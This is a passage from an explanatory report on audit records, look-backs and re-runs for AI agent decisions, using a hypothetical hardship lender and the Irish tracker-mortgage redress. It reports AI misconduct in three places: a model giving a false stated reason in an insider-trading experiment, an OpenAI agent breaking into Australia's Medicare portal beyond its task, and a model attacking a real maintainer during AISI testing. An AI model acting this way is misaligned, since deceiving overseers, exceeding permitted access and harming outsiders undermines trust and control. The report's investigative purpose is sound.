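The trace back to the guide worked because the hardship agent's record included the statement agent's run number. Monitoring software usually creates these links by giving each task a trace number and each step its own number. Each step's record also includes the number of the step that started it. When one program calls another, it passes the numbers along. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, OpenTelemetry's conventions now cover this hand-off for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools.

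Session numbers are easy to lose when work passes between agents. Sharif's draft requires an agent that splits its work into parallel paths to give each path its own session number, and to cite that number in the parent's record of the delegation. But the draft's list of fields for a delegation has no place for the number. Two companies could follow the draft and still put the number in different places, and a reviewer would then have to match the records by hand. Whoever runs the software that passes work between agents should specify where the number goes and test that the link between the parent's record and each path survives.

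The lender can't count on other companies to store its reference numbers, so it should record theirs. For a model call, that is the response ID the supplier returns, which OpenTelemetry recommends recording. For a credit check, it is the agency's reference and a copy of the report. A reference alone is useful only as long as the other company keeps the file it refers to.

Trace numbers also cover too short a period. A borrower might apply in October, send more documents in November, complain in January and lose a car in June, and each event could produce a separate trace. To connect them, the lender needs a permanent decision number attached to every later event. It also needs a stable customer number, since people change their names, email addresses and loans.

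### What current formats leave out

OpenTelemetry's conventions give monitoring tools a shared set of names for what happens in an AI system, while Sharif's draft is for audit. Both formats need additions to produce the hardship record.

| What the lender needs | OpenTelemetry | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | No field for model calls, searches or tools | No field |
| Text given to the model | Off by default | Fingerprint only |
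| Policy passages | Off by default; a document number and relevance score are enough | No record type for searches; optional policy reference |
| Model version | Requested and answering model, where available | Optional |
| Tool inputs and responses | Off by default | Fingerprints only |
| Memory read and written | No field for model calls, searches or tools | No record type |
| Account before and after | No field for model calls, searches or tools | No field |

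OpenTelemetry does not record instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. A lender that keeps the default settings will know how long each model call took and how much text it involved, but will not have the text itself. Even if the lender turns on content recording, the record may be incomplete, because OpenTelemetry's conventions allow logging software to shorten or filter the content.

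For live systems, OpenTelemetry suggests keeping the content in a separate store and putting a reference to it in the trace. This suits a look-back because the lender can restrict access to borrowers' details without losing them. But OpenTelemetry still lists the guidance for writing those references as a to-do, so each firm has to devise its own method.

The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that the main concepts had settled, but that field names could still change and nobody had published a date for a stable version. OpenTelemetry has moved the conventions to their own repository (*Moved*), which TrueFoundry describes as still in development. Two years of hardship records could easily span several sets of field names, so each record should include the version of the format it uses.

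Sharif's draft is at an earlier stage. It is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and it expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. It requires 12 fields in each record, including the agent, its software version, the action and the outcome, and links the records so that later changes to them can be detected.

Sharif bars raw inputs and outputs from the audit records to protect privacy, and this is the main obstacle to reviewing past decisions. The records instead contain hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. Anyone who has the original data can check that it matches its hash, but nobody can recover a policy document from the hash alone.

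In the draft's example, six records cover the 1.21 seconds in which an agent checks a £500 payment against sanctions lists, approves it and sends it. A reviewer can read the agent's version, the policy number, the model's name and the result of the sanctions check. The details sent to the payment tool, which would have to identify the payee, appear only as a fingerprint. If the payment went to the wrong person, the reviewer would need another system to find out who received it.

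Sharif allows a firm to keep the raw data elsewhere, linked by record number, but describes this as being for debugging. The hardship lender should treat that store as evidence, because engineers tend to delete debugging data once a system is working, and the lender would then have no data to check against the fingerprints.

### What research has neglected

Academic research on agents has focused more on helping them remember than on checking how they used their memories. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works by the stages of memory they cover, counting a work once for each stage. They found 269 on retrieving memories and 200 on writing them, but only 88 on auditing their use, 66 on forgetting and 27 on undoing the effects of a bad memory. Only 72 consider what authorises a memory to influence an action. None reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it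 takes.

They began with 97 works and added 338 in 15 rounds of searching, mostly covering 2023 to 2026. In eight of those rounds, which added 171 works, they looked mainly for research on subjects such as authority, deletion and rollback, so the shortage is unlikely to be due to a failure to look. A second person coded 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels, and agreement on the stages was 0.82.

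Even the figure of 27 overstates what is available for redress, because it combines reversing a stored note, unwinding a half-finished task, and undoing something that has already happened in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues describe this last kind as rarer still, though a borrower whose car has been repossessed would care about it most.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on provenance, which they found by following citations from 15 starting points. Fifty-one had passed peer review, 17 had not, and three were standards or specifications. No second person independently checked which works were selected or how they were labelled, so the findings are less reliable. The reviewers found few systems that record detailed provenance and use it for more than one purpose, such as both checking claims and auditing actions. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the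 whole chain from source to action.

Both surveys cover research rather than the products a lender might buy, and commercial tools may do better. But without a benchmark for the whole chain, the lender can't rely on a supplier's score. It could instead run its own test before launch by planting a faulty policy document in a trial system, processing a few hundred invented requests, and asking someone who doesn't know which document is faulty to find it from the records.

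### What the model's written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not explain the decision. Wang and colleagues treat it as an output of the model, like the letter, rather than an observation of the process behind the decision. A model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a note it never mentions. In the insider trading experiment described earlier, the stated reason was false.

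The text is still worth keeping. It shows what the model wrote at the time, and a reviewer can check some of its statements. If the reasoning mentions an income of £700 and no input contains that figure, the reviewer has found an error. If the ground for refusal in the reasoning differs from the one in the letter, the borrower may have received a misleading explanation, which could matter in a complaint.

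An agent's stated reason can't establish whether the faulty guide caused a refusal. In the example, the hardship agent's stated reason, that essential costs exceeded income, accurately described the figures it received but didn't reveal that £480 was missing. Suppose instead that the statement agent had written, "I counted wages only, as the Income Guide requires." That would be a good lead, but the agent might have left out the benefit even under a correct guide. To find out, the lender would have to correct the guide and rerun the step several times, because the answers vary.

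For a look-back, the safest rule is to use the model's reasoning to add cases to the review, but never to exclude them. A refusal deserves review if its reasoning cites the guide, but other refusals may also have depended on the guide, and a borrower shouldn't lose a remedy because the model left something out. Reviewers need the text of the reasoning to apply this rule, but Sharif would put only an optional fingerprint of it in the audit record.

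### Why a sample of the records is not enough

Engineers often keep only a sample of traces. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, says that unchecked trace data can quickly fill storage and run up bills. A sample is enough to check whether the agent has become slower since last week, but not enough for a look-back, because each borrower is owed a separate answer.

Suppose the hardship lender kept a random 10% of its traces, and the faulty guide had changed the outcome of 3,000 of the 18,000 refusals. About 1,800 refusals would have a trace, about 300 of them affected. The lender could use this sample to estimate the total at between about 2,700 and 3,300, which is accurate enough for setting money aside. But it would have identified only about 300 of the affected borrowers. The other 2,700 or so would be among the 16,200 borrowers with no trace, and the lender would have to investigate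 all of those by other means or pay some on the basis of proxy values.

Sampling can also begin without anyone on the agent team choosing it. By OpenTelemetry's default, as New Relic describes it, an agent keeps every trace it starts itself, but when another program started the task, the agent keeps its trace only if that program is keeping its own. If the lender's website keeps one trace in ten, the agent behind it will do the same. Having each agent sample independently can be worse. If the hardship agent and the statement agent each kept a random 10%, only about 1% of decisions would have both halves, or 180 of the 18,000 refusals.

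Some teams keep every trace that contains an error and only a sample of the rest. This would discard most of the evidence about the faulty hardship refusals, because they involved no technical errors. The tools worked, the letters went out, and Sharif's format would record the outcome of each action as "success".

A different weakness of summaries is that someone has to decide what matters before anyone knows what went wrong. "Refused: no money left after essential costs" is a fair summary of H-31882, but it would be equally fair for a borrower with no income. The benefit payment and the version of the guide distinguish the two cases, and a sensible person writing a short summary would probably leave out both. Summaries are useful for searching the records, as long as the lender keeps the originals.

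A firm can still control its monitoring costs without losing this evidence. OpenTelemetry allows logging software to send the full content to a separate store whether or not the trace is sampled. The feature is optional, so the lender should check that its software supports it. Engineers could then sample traces to watch for faults while the separate store keeps all 60,000 decisions. The lender needs the 42,000 grants as well as the refusals, because a borrower whose income the agent understated may have received a plan with lower payments over a longer period and paid more interest as a result.

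## Finding everyone a faulty decision affected

The hardship lender has traced one refusal, H-31882, to a faulty Income Guide. It now needs to find the affected group, meaning everyone whose decision has the same error. Their decisions are among the 60,000 it has stored, and most of these people have never complained.

### Turning the fault into a test

"The guide leaves out disability benefit" is a fair description of the fault, but nobody can search records for it. The lender has to restate it as conditions that each decision either meets or doesn't:

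1. A faulty version of the guide was in the statement agent's input, or one of the agents read a saved note that came from an earlier assessment made with that version.
2. The borrower's bank statements showed disability benefit.
3. The income behind the decision left the benefit out.

The lender has to settle the dates before it runs the test. Version 7 of the guide was at fault in H-31882, but earlier versions may have had the same gap, so somebody must read back through them to the last correct one. The period also extends past the day the lender corrects the guide, because any later decision that relies on a note like N-88 belongs in the group.

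Each condition depends on a stored field, and some fields will be blank. The test therefore needs a third answer, "cannot tell". With invented numbers, the search might go like this, each row starting from the decisions that met the condition above it:

| Condition | Met | Not met | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty guide, or a note based on it, behind the decision | 52,000 | 7,400 | 600 |
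| Disability benefit in the bank statements | 7,000 | 44,700 | 300 |
| Benefit missing from the income used | 6,500 | 400 | 100 |

The lender now has 6,500 decisions based on the wrong income, 1,000 that need a person to look at the file, and 52,500 exclusions. If it counted the 1,000 as exclusions, borrowers would lose out because of gaps in the lender's own records.

Suppose that 4,000 of the 6,500 are refusals and 2,500 are grants. Some of the refusals would have been made anyway, but a wide test based on recorded facts still takes less work to run, and is easier for an outsider to check, than a search only for borrowers who could have afforded a plan. The narrower search would miss the grants, and the lender would have to work out what should have happened before it knew whose cases to examine.

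Before relying on the test, the lender should run it on known cases, including H-31882 and every upheld complaint about income. If the test misses any of them, it is too narrow. The lender should also suspend late fees, default reports and repossessions for the 6,500 and the 1,000 while it works out who is owed what.

### The Irish tracker mortgages

British car lenders struggled to find affected customers because they had lost records. Irish lenders left out thousands of mortgage borrowers largely because of how they interpreted documents they still had.

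Tracker mortgages, which charge the European Central Bank's interest rate plus a set margin, became popular in Ireland between 2003 and 2008. When rates rose from 2006, many borrowers fixed their rate for a few years, and some had a right to return to a tracker afterwards. In 2008 lenders faced higher funding costs and stopped offering trackers to new customers. They also failed to give trackers back to some existing customers who were entitled to them.

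The Central Bank of Ireland's *Tracker Mortgage Examination Final Report* (2019) illustrates the result with a borrower called Mary. Her contract entitled her to a tracker rate of 0.95 percentage points above the European rate at the end of every fixed period. When her second fixed period ended in 2009, her lender put her on a standard variable rate of 4% instead. The European rate then stayed at or near zero for almost a decade, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Bank of Ireland fined €100.5m over tracker mortgage scandal*, so the difference accumulated. Mary's lender offered her €41,232.

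The Central Bank, which supervises Irish lenders, had been dealing with such cases one lender at a time since 2008. In December 2015 it began examining the whole industry. It contacted 15 lenders, and 11 of them had customers who were affected.

It defined the search broadly. An account was in scope if it had ever been on a tracker, or if its contract gave a right to one or an option to take one. The search covered the period from the day each lender first offered trackers to the end of 2015, and included loans that borrowers had since repaid or moved elsewhere. To find these accounts, the lenders began with more than two million mortgages.

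The lenders then had to divide the accounts in scope into groups and test every group for faults. The Central Bank also told them to consider whether their letters and forms could have influenced a customer's choice about a tracker. They also had to review all tracker complaints again, looking at the issue the customer had raised, whatever the lender or the ombudsman had decided at the time.

A sound test also excludes people the decision did not affect. The report describes a borrower called Paul, whose lender offered him a tracker in 2007 as one of several options. He chose a fixed rate, and by the time the fixed term ended the lender had withdrawn trackers. Paul had never been on a tracker, and his documents clearly said he would move to a standard variable rate. The Central Bank agreed he was not affected.

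### Whom Bank of Ireland left out

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Enforcement Action* (2022) against Bank of Ireland gives the most detailed account of how a lender can define the affected group too narrowly. The bank had used an offer letter and a rate-change form that did not make clear whether customers could return to a tracker mortgage. The Central Bank raised this in 2010, and in 2011 the bank began a voluntary review of past cases. It returned 2,819 customers to trackers with redress and offered trackers to another 2,409 as their fixed periods ended, but it left out several groups of customers with much the same problem.

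| Group | How the bank treated them | Why that was wrong | When the bank included them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,650 customers who signed the form before a new consumer code began in 2006 | Excluded them because of the signing date | They had received exactly the same documents as customers the bank compensated | November 2017 |
| Almost 3,000 customers the Central Bank asked about in 2014 | Decided that 90% had no right to the offer of a tracker | They had the same offer letter and a very similar form | November 2017 |
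| Certain staff with mortgages | Told those who complained that a staff notice about trackers was clear | The bank had acknowledged internally that the notice was confusing | November 2017 |
| Customers with "split mortgage" accounts | Corrected only the accounts of those who complained or asked | The bank had known since 2011 that its look-back had missed some of them | September 2016 |

The signing date determined which consumer code applied, but it did not affect whether a customer could understand the form. The hardship lender would make a similar mistake if it excluded everyone who applied by telephone because the error was discovered in web requests. A useful safeguard is to compare the people each rule excludes with those it leaves in. If their records match on every condition in the fault test, the rule's author should have to explain in writing why the rule matters.

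Bank of Ireland also knew of cases its rule had got wrong. In 2011 the financial ombudsman upheld complaints from customers whom the bank had excluded for signing too early. The bank began settling such complaints and moved those customers to trackers, while others with identical forms stayed on higher rates because they hadn't complained. An internal review identified the problem again in 2014, but the bank continued the practice.

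The bank admitted that limitations in its computer systems had made it miss some affected customers in both the 2011 look-back and the later examination. For example, staff had set up some accounts under the wrong product code, so the loan moved to the wrong rate when a discount ended. A search that relies on product codes will miss customers whose code is wrong.

The bank's directors decided which groups to include without some of the key information. In September 2016 the bank reported 4,256 newly identified accounts to the Central Bank, most of which involved operational mistakes. It continued to maintain until November 2017 that its documents could not have confused the average customer.

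The Central Bank had told lenders to prevent further harm to anyone who might be affected, but Bank of Ireland at first misread the instruction and let steps towards repossession continue. Even after correcting this, it did not tell customers who called about selling their homes that it might owe them money. These failures affected 1,208 accounts, and owners lost seven family homes and one rental property.

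### How the regulator enlarged the group

The Central Bank concentrated on accounts that lenders had put in scope but called unaffected. Its inspectors tested these files at the lenders' offices. For the five largest lenders, it also took their data and rebuilt the groups itself to check the results. It then picked out the accounts with the highest risk of error, which were those in scope and not on a tracker that the lender had called unaffected. It tested more of these files and demanded an explanation backed by evidence.

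The work took more than 3,000 days on site. The lenders had found about 13,000 affected accounts themselves, and the challenge added about 20,000, or 60% of the final total. Payments under the examination averaged roughly €19,000 an account, so if those 20,000 accounts were typical, their owners received about €385 million.

Including about 7,100 accounts that lenders had dealt with separately, the total was 40,100 at the end of May 2019. By then, lenders had paid €683 million, and customers had lost 99 homes and 216 rental properties because of the failures. By July 2022, the figures had risen to about 42,000 customers and €737 million, according to Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2022).

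The Central Bank also fined the lenders a total of about €279 million. Bank of Ireland paid €100.5 million for failings that affected 15,910 accounts. Allied Irish Banks paid €83.3 million for failings that affected another 10,015 (Central Bank of Ireland, *Allied Irish Banks p.l.c. reprimanded and fined €83,300,000*, 2022), and its subsidiary EBS paid €13.4 million. The other fines were €37.8 million for Ulster Bank, €21 million for Permanent TSB, €18.3 million for KBC and €4.5 million for Springboard.

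### Checking the people left out

The hardship lender can't count on a regulator to spend 3,000 days on its exclusions. Having someone fully review a random sample of the excluded records takes less work, but the result is easy to misread.

Suppose a lender with one million exclusions reviews 300 of them and finds nobody affected. If a share *p* of all the exclusions are wrong, the probability that 300 random files contain none of the wrong ones is:

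(1 − p)^300

When *p* is 1%, this comes to 4.9%. So if 1% or more of the exclusions were wrong, the lender would get a clean sample less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this 1% the 95% upper limit on the error rate. For a clean sample of *n* files, the limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Among one million exclusions, 1% is 10,000 people. The lender may in fact have missed nobody, but its 300 clean files can't rule out about 10,000 mistakes. A larger sample lowers the limit in proportion:

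| Files reviewed, with none affected | 95% upper limit | People the lender could still have missed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

At 20 minutes a file, reviewing 300 files takes 100 hours and reviewing 30,000 takes 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. Reviewing more than that adds little, because if the lender had missed ten people, it would have to read about a quarter of the million files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

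If reviewers checked 300 of the hardship lender's 52,500 exclusions and found no mistakes, there could still be about 525 mistakes in the full set. If they checked 3,000 and found none, that number would fall to about 50. Reviewing 3,000 files seems reasonable, given that some of the excluded borrowers may have lost a car.

These limits assume that the reviewer recognises every mistake. If the reviewer spots only half of them, the limit doubles, from 1% to 2% for a sample of 300. The lender can measure what share of mistakes the reviewer catches by slipping in files it already knows are affected. The reviewer shouldn't see the original label, and shouldn't have helped to write the fault test.

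Irish lenders initially left out about 20,000 affected accounts from more than two million, which is close to 1%. A random sample of 300 exclusions would have contained about three of them. But a reviewer who agreed with Bank of Ireland that the forms were clear would have approved the exclusion of any customer who had lost a tracker because of those forms. Reviewers can use a sample to find where staff applied a rule badly, but they can find that the rule itself is wrong only if they are free to question it.

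A targeted sample finds more mistakes than a random one when the mistakes are concentrated in one group. Suppose that 20,000 of the million excluded borrowers mentioned illness in their requests, and that the lender wrongly excluded one in ten of these, or 2,000 people, and nobody else. A random sample of 300 from the whole million has a 55% chance of including none of the 2,000. If the lender instead draws its 300 from the borrowers who mentioned illness, it should find about 30 of them.

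The Central Bank took this approach with its high-risk accounts. But somebody must first suspect where the mistakes are, and a targeted sample gives no information about the other 980,000 exclusions. The lender should therefore take both random and targeted samples, and keep the results separate. It can't apply a 3/*n* limit to the whole million from files it chose because they looked suspicious.

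If even one of the 300 randomly chosen files is affected, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or nearly 16,000 people in a million. Paying only that borrower would repeat Bank of Ireland's treatment of complaints. The lender needs to find out why the test missed the case, correct the test, and run it again on every record. It should then draw a new sample, because it adjusted the test to fit the old one.

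### From decisions to people

The fault test produces a list of decision numbers. To provide redress, the lender has to turn that into a list of people, and one borrower may have made three requests, or one loan may have two borrowers. How easily the lender can match decisions to people depends on how it designed its records.

The lender has to be able to trace each person by customer number even after its own systems change. When it merges duplicate customer files or replaces its software, it should keep a table linking the old numbers to the new ones. It should also keep the numbers of people who have left. The Irish examination covered borrowers who had switched to other lenders, and the Central Bank got lenders to compensate some of them for losses after the switch.

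**Searchable versions.** The lender should copy the guide's version number, the other version numbers and the numbers of any saved notes the agent read into separate fields, because they are hard to search for inside a long block of stored text. One search should then return every decision that used a given version or note. A good trial before launch is to pick one passage from the policy library and time how long an engineer takes to list everyone whose case involved it.

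**Joint borrowers.** The Irish report gives its total of 40,100 sometimes as customers and sometimes as accounts, so the number of people harmed is uncertain. A couple with one mortgage may have been counted once. The record of H-31882 has the same weakness because it names only borrower 20417. If that loan has a second borrower, a default could appear on both credit files, and the two borrowers may since have separated. The record should list everyone party to the loan on the day of the decision.

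A faulty lending decision can affect people who aren't the lender's customers. When a borrower stops paying, a guarantor may have to pay instead. A partner may have relied on the repossessed car to get to work. In Ireland, tenants may have had to leave some of the 216 rental properties, but the Central Bank's figures cover only the borrowers. A lender can record guarantors in advance, but it will usually learn about partners and tenants only by asking the borrower, so its review should include asking about them.

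A search of the lender's 60,000 decisions won't find people who never applied because of the faulty guide. Suppose the lender's website also has a chatbot that answers questions from that guide. A woman living on disability benefit asks whether it counts as income, is told that it doesn't, and doesn't apply, so the lender has no decision about her to find. The Irish rule about letters and forms that influenced a customer's choice dealt with a related problem, though those customers had mortgages their lenders could look up.

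To find people like her, the lender would need to keep records of enquiries and abandoned applications, with a customer number where the person had logged in. It should also keep dated copies of what its website and chatbot told people about who qualifies. Some of the people who were put off will not have left a name, and the lender can reach them only through a public notice. It can estimate their number if it knows how often borrowers asked about benefits and then stopped.

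Addresses go out of date while a fault goes unnoticed. Bank of Ireland admitted failing to keep its customer records up to date. Across the Irish lenders, 2% of affected accounts were still awaiting payment in May 2019, mainly because the lender had only just identified them or couldn't reach the customer. The hardship lender should keep each person's current contact details separate from the decision record, with the date somebody last confirmed them. If it overwrites the old address everywhere, it will lose the evidence of where it sent the refusal.

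### An outsider harmed by an agent: the Medicare breach

An AI agent can also harm an organisation that has no dealings with the firm running it. In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not learn of the break-in until September.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian body, the agent moved on to the Medicare portal. It found a way to get the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password, and retrieved public and non-public data.

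OpenAI's security team found the breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and had documented it by 12 August. A random sample of a few thousand runs would almost certainly have missed it, so OpenAI had to search the whole set for signs that an agent had gone somewhere it shouldn't have.

It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator found out nine days after the email arrived, and the government was responsible for that part of the delay.

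OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and acknowledged that it should have responded better.

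The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* later found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

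To find affected people and organisations that are not its customers, a firm has to search by what its agents accessed or contacted. OpenAI could not have found Services Australia by customer number, because Services Australia was not the customer in this task. Each tool call should therefore record the outside system it reached, the organisation that runs it, and whether the agent read, changed or created anything there. The hardship agent's records need the same fields for the credit agencies, employers and email addresses it contacts, because a letter about one borrower's income may have gone to somebody else.

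The firm also needs a way to reach those organisations quickly. For each outside system its agents use regularly, it can record which person or team handles urgent reports. It won't have a contact for a system that an agent was never supposed to enter, so somebody should start looking for one the day the breach is discovered. Until the firm tells the organisations about the breach, they can't close the gap that let the agent in or check their own records for damage that the agent's trace doesn't show.

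## Running a past decision again

The hardship lender has found 4,000 refusals based on an income that left out disability benefit. It still has to work out which of those borrowers would have received a reduced payment under a correct Income Guide. Some cases need only arithmetic, such as H-31882, where the borrower could clearly afford the cheapest plan once the benefit was counted, so the lender's policy determines the outcome. Other cases depend on judgement. A hypothetical borrower, Ruth, has about £95 left in most months but nothing in the months when her heating bill arrives. One careful clerk might have granted her request and another refused it, and the agent could also have made either decision.

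The lender might run Ruth's case again for three purposes, each of which needs different evidence. To show what happened, the lender replays the stored run, which doesn't need the model. To learn whether the agent tends to refuse a borrower like Ruth, the lender re-runs her case many times with nothing changed. This requires the original model and everything it had to work with. To estimate what would have happened without the fault, the lender also needs a second set of re-runs with only the guide corrected.

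Replays and re-runs provide different kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse. A replay that ends in refusal 20 times out of 20 shows only that the recording works. If 200 re-runs with the correct guide produce 20 refusals, the lender still can't tell what effect the fault had until it knows how often the agent refuses Ruth with the flawed guide.

### Why the same input can give different answers

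Some of the variation is deliberate. A model gives a score to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. The temperature setting controls how strongly it favours them. If the lender stored the random seed, the software can make the same random choices again. At temperature 0, the software should make no random choices.

But the scores themselves can change, because of the rounding described earlier. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more figures, but a model does an enormous number of additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example of eight numbers that should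 add up to zero but produced 102 different totals when added in different orders.

Thinking Machines Lab found that, for language models, the order of additions changes mainly because the size of the batch changes. To keep its chips busy, a server processes requests from many customers in a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. With one request in the batch, it might split a sum between two processors and add the halves. With four, it might give each sum to one processor, which adds the numbers in a row. Many engineers had instead blamed the chips, which do thousands of sums at once and may finish them in an unpredictable sequence, but a server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers. So the decision on a borderline hardship request could depend on how many other customers were using the server at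 that moment, and the lender has no way to record that.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

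Two runs can produce different text and still reach the same decision, but a small early difference can grow. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most had little in common. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that write out long reasoning before they decide are especially prone to this divergence, and that answers also change with the type and number of chips.

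If the lender rents its model, the supplier can change the chips or the serving software without changing the model's name, so the entry "model-m-2025-08-14" in the record of H-31882 would be the same before and after. The lender can catch some of these changes by sending the same 50 invented hardship requests several times each week and keeping the answers. If the refusal rate shifts and stays at the new level, something has probably changed, and the dated answers show roughly when.

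### The price of repeatable answers

Repeatable answers would make a look-back easier. If the lender re-ran Ruth's case and got back the stored text word for word, it would have strong evidence that it had reassembled the original system. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a model can give repeatable answers, but more slowly. A standard server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, while the lab's first repeatable version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42.

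Serving programs soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a repeatable mode for the SGLang program within weeks, and a rival program, vLLM, has one too. Researchers have since measured what such modes cost and looked for cheaper methods:

- In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server was handling 11 requests at 931 tokens a second. When just one of them needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slower routines, and the speed fell to about 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed and then checks only the requests that need to be repeatable, redoing any part that fails.
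- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that batch-invariant routines cut a server's output by up to 74%. Their own method pads every batch to the same size while the model is writing, so that the fast standard routines always add in the same order. It produced 15% to 324% more output than the batch-invariant routines.
- *EigenAI* (2026) reports that purpose-built routines added only about 1.8% to response times.

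These figures come from different models, chips and workloads, so they don't show which method is cheapest for a particular firm. The hardship lender may not need any of these methods. It makes only about 82 decisions a day, so on its own machine it could process them one at a time, which removes the effect of batching. This would be impractical for a large supplier, and a lender that rents its model has to accept whatever the supplier offers.

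A mode advertised as repeatable may also fail to reproduce results exactly. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang on two small models by checking whether the token scores matched exactly. Three of the four set-ups passed every test on Llama3.1-8B, but on Gemma3-4B all four failed some tests of every kind. One vLLM set-up matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the server split a long input into pieces of different sizes. Some of these mismatches would be too small to change a word, but the lender should test the mode on its own model before relying on it.

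Qin and colleagues built their own server and proved mathematically that it avoids these differences, given certain assumptions about the chips and supporting software. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, though it runs on only one chip at a time. The proof covers only a fixed model on a fixed set-up, and Zhao and colleagues state the same condition for their method. A lender that replaces its chips may therefore be unable to reproduce earlier decisions.

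If the lender re-runs Ruth's case with the correct guide on a repeatable server, it will get the same answer every time, which can make a borderline case look certain. Slightly different wording in the corrected sentence might have changed the answer. The lender should therefore re-run the case with several equally good wordings of the correction or, if the agent normally runs at a temperature above 0, with different seeds.

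### What a re-run needs

Most of the fields in the decision record are enough for a replay, but a re-run needs more because the agent may do something it didn't do the first time.

| What to preserve | Why a re-run needs it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, or guaranteed access to them | A different model may make a different decision |
| The serving software, and the type and number of chips | They affect how the scores are rounded |
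| Settings, including temperature, seed and number format | They affect both the scores and the choice of token |
| The whole policy library and the search software, as they stood | A corrected document may change which passages the search returns |
| Tool responses, and working copies of the tools | The agent may call a tool with figures that nobody stored a response for |
| A copy of the environment, with account data, agent memory and the date | The agent should face the borrower's circumstances on the day of the decision |

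H-31882 shows why stored tool responses may not be enough. With the correct guide, the affordability calculator should receive a higher income than it did in the original run. There is no stored response for that figure, so the lender needs version 3.1 of the calculator itself. If the agent then grants the request, it will call a tool that sets up a payment plan, which it never called in the original run.

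The copy of the environment must be cut off from the outside world. Otherwise, 200 re-runs could send Ruth 200 letters. The copy should also show the date of the original decision, because an agent that sees today's date might reject bank statements from 2025 as too old. The agent's memory should hold only what it held before that decision, since a later note like N-88 would reveal the conclusion that the lender is trying to test.

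The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and without them nobody can run it. A lender can keep its own copy of a model with downloadable weights, but if it rents access to a model, it depends on the supplier's policy. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It doesn't promise that customers can use a model after retirement, explaining that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number.

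So far Anthropic has made an exception for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service. Firms that want to connect their own software to the model can apply for access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for every later model. Neither commitment covers the serving software, so a firm that regains access may find the old weights running on a new system.

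The hardship lender should therefore ask for access to retired models in its contract. A workable clause would let the lender or an independent reviewer run a retired model on stored cases for as long as a look-back could happen. It would also set the price and require the supplier to give notice of changes to the serving software. If the supplier refuses and later announces a model's retirement, the lender should finish the re-runs for any open review before the model is withdrawn.

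### How the UK AI Security Institute re-ran an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used re-runs to investigate an incident in July 2026. While AISI was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the model attacked a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the maintainer as simulated, so the investigators wanted to know whether better information would have prevented the attack.

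Long-running agents periodically write a summary of their work so far, which replaces the full history in the model's input. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) couldn't rely on the same situation arising again if they restarted from the beginning, so they made such a summary at the point just before the attack, edited it, and let the model carry on from there. Another AI system, which had no internet access, simulated the tool responses, guided by the records of the incident.

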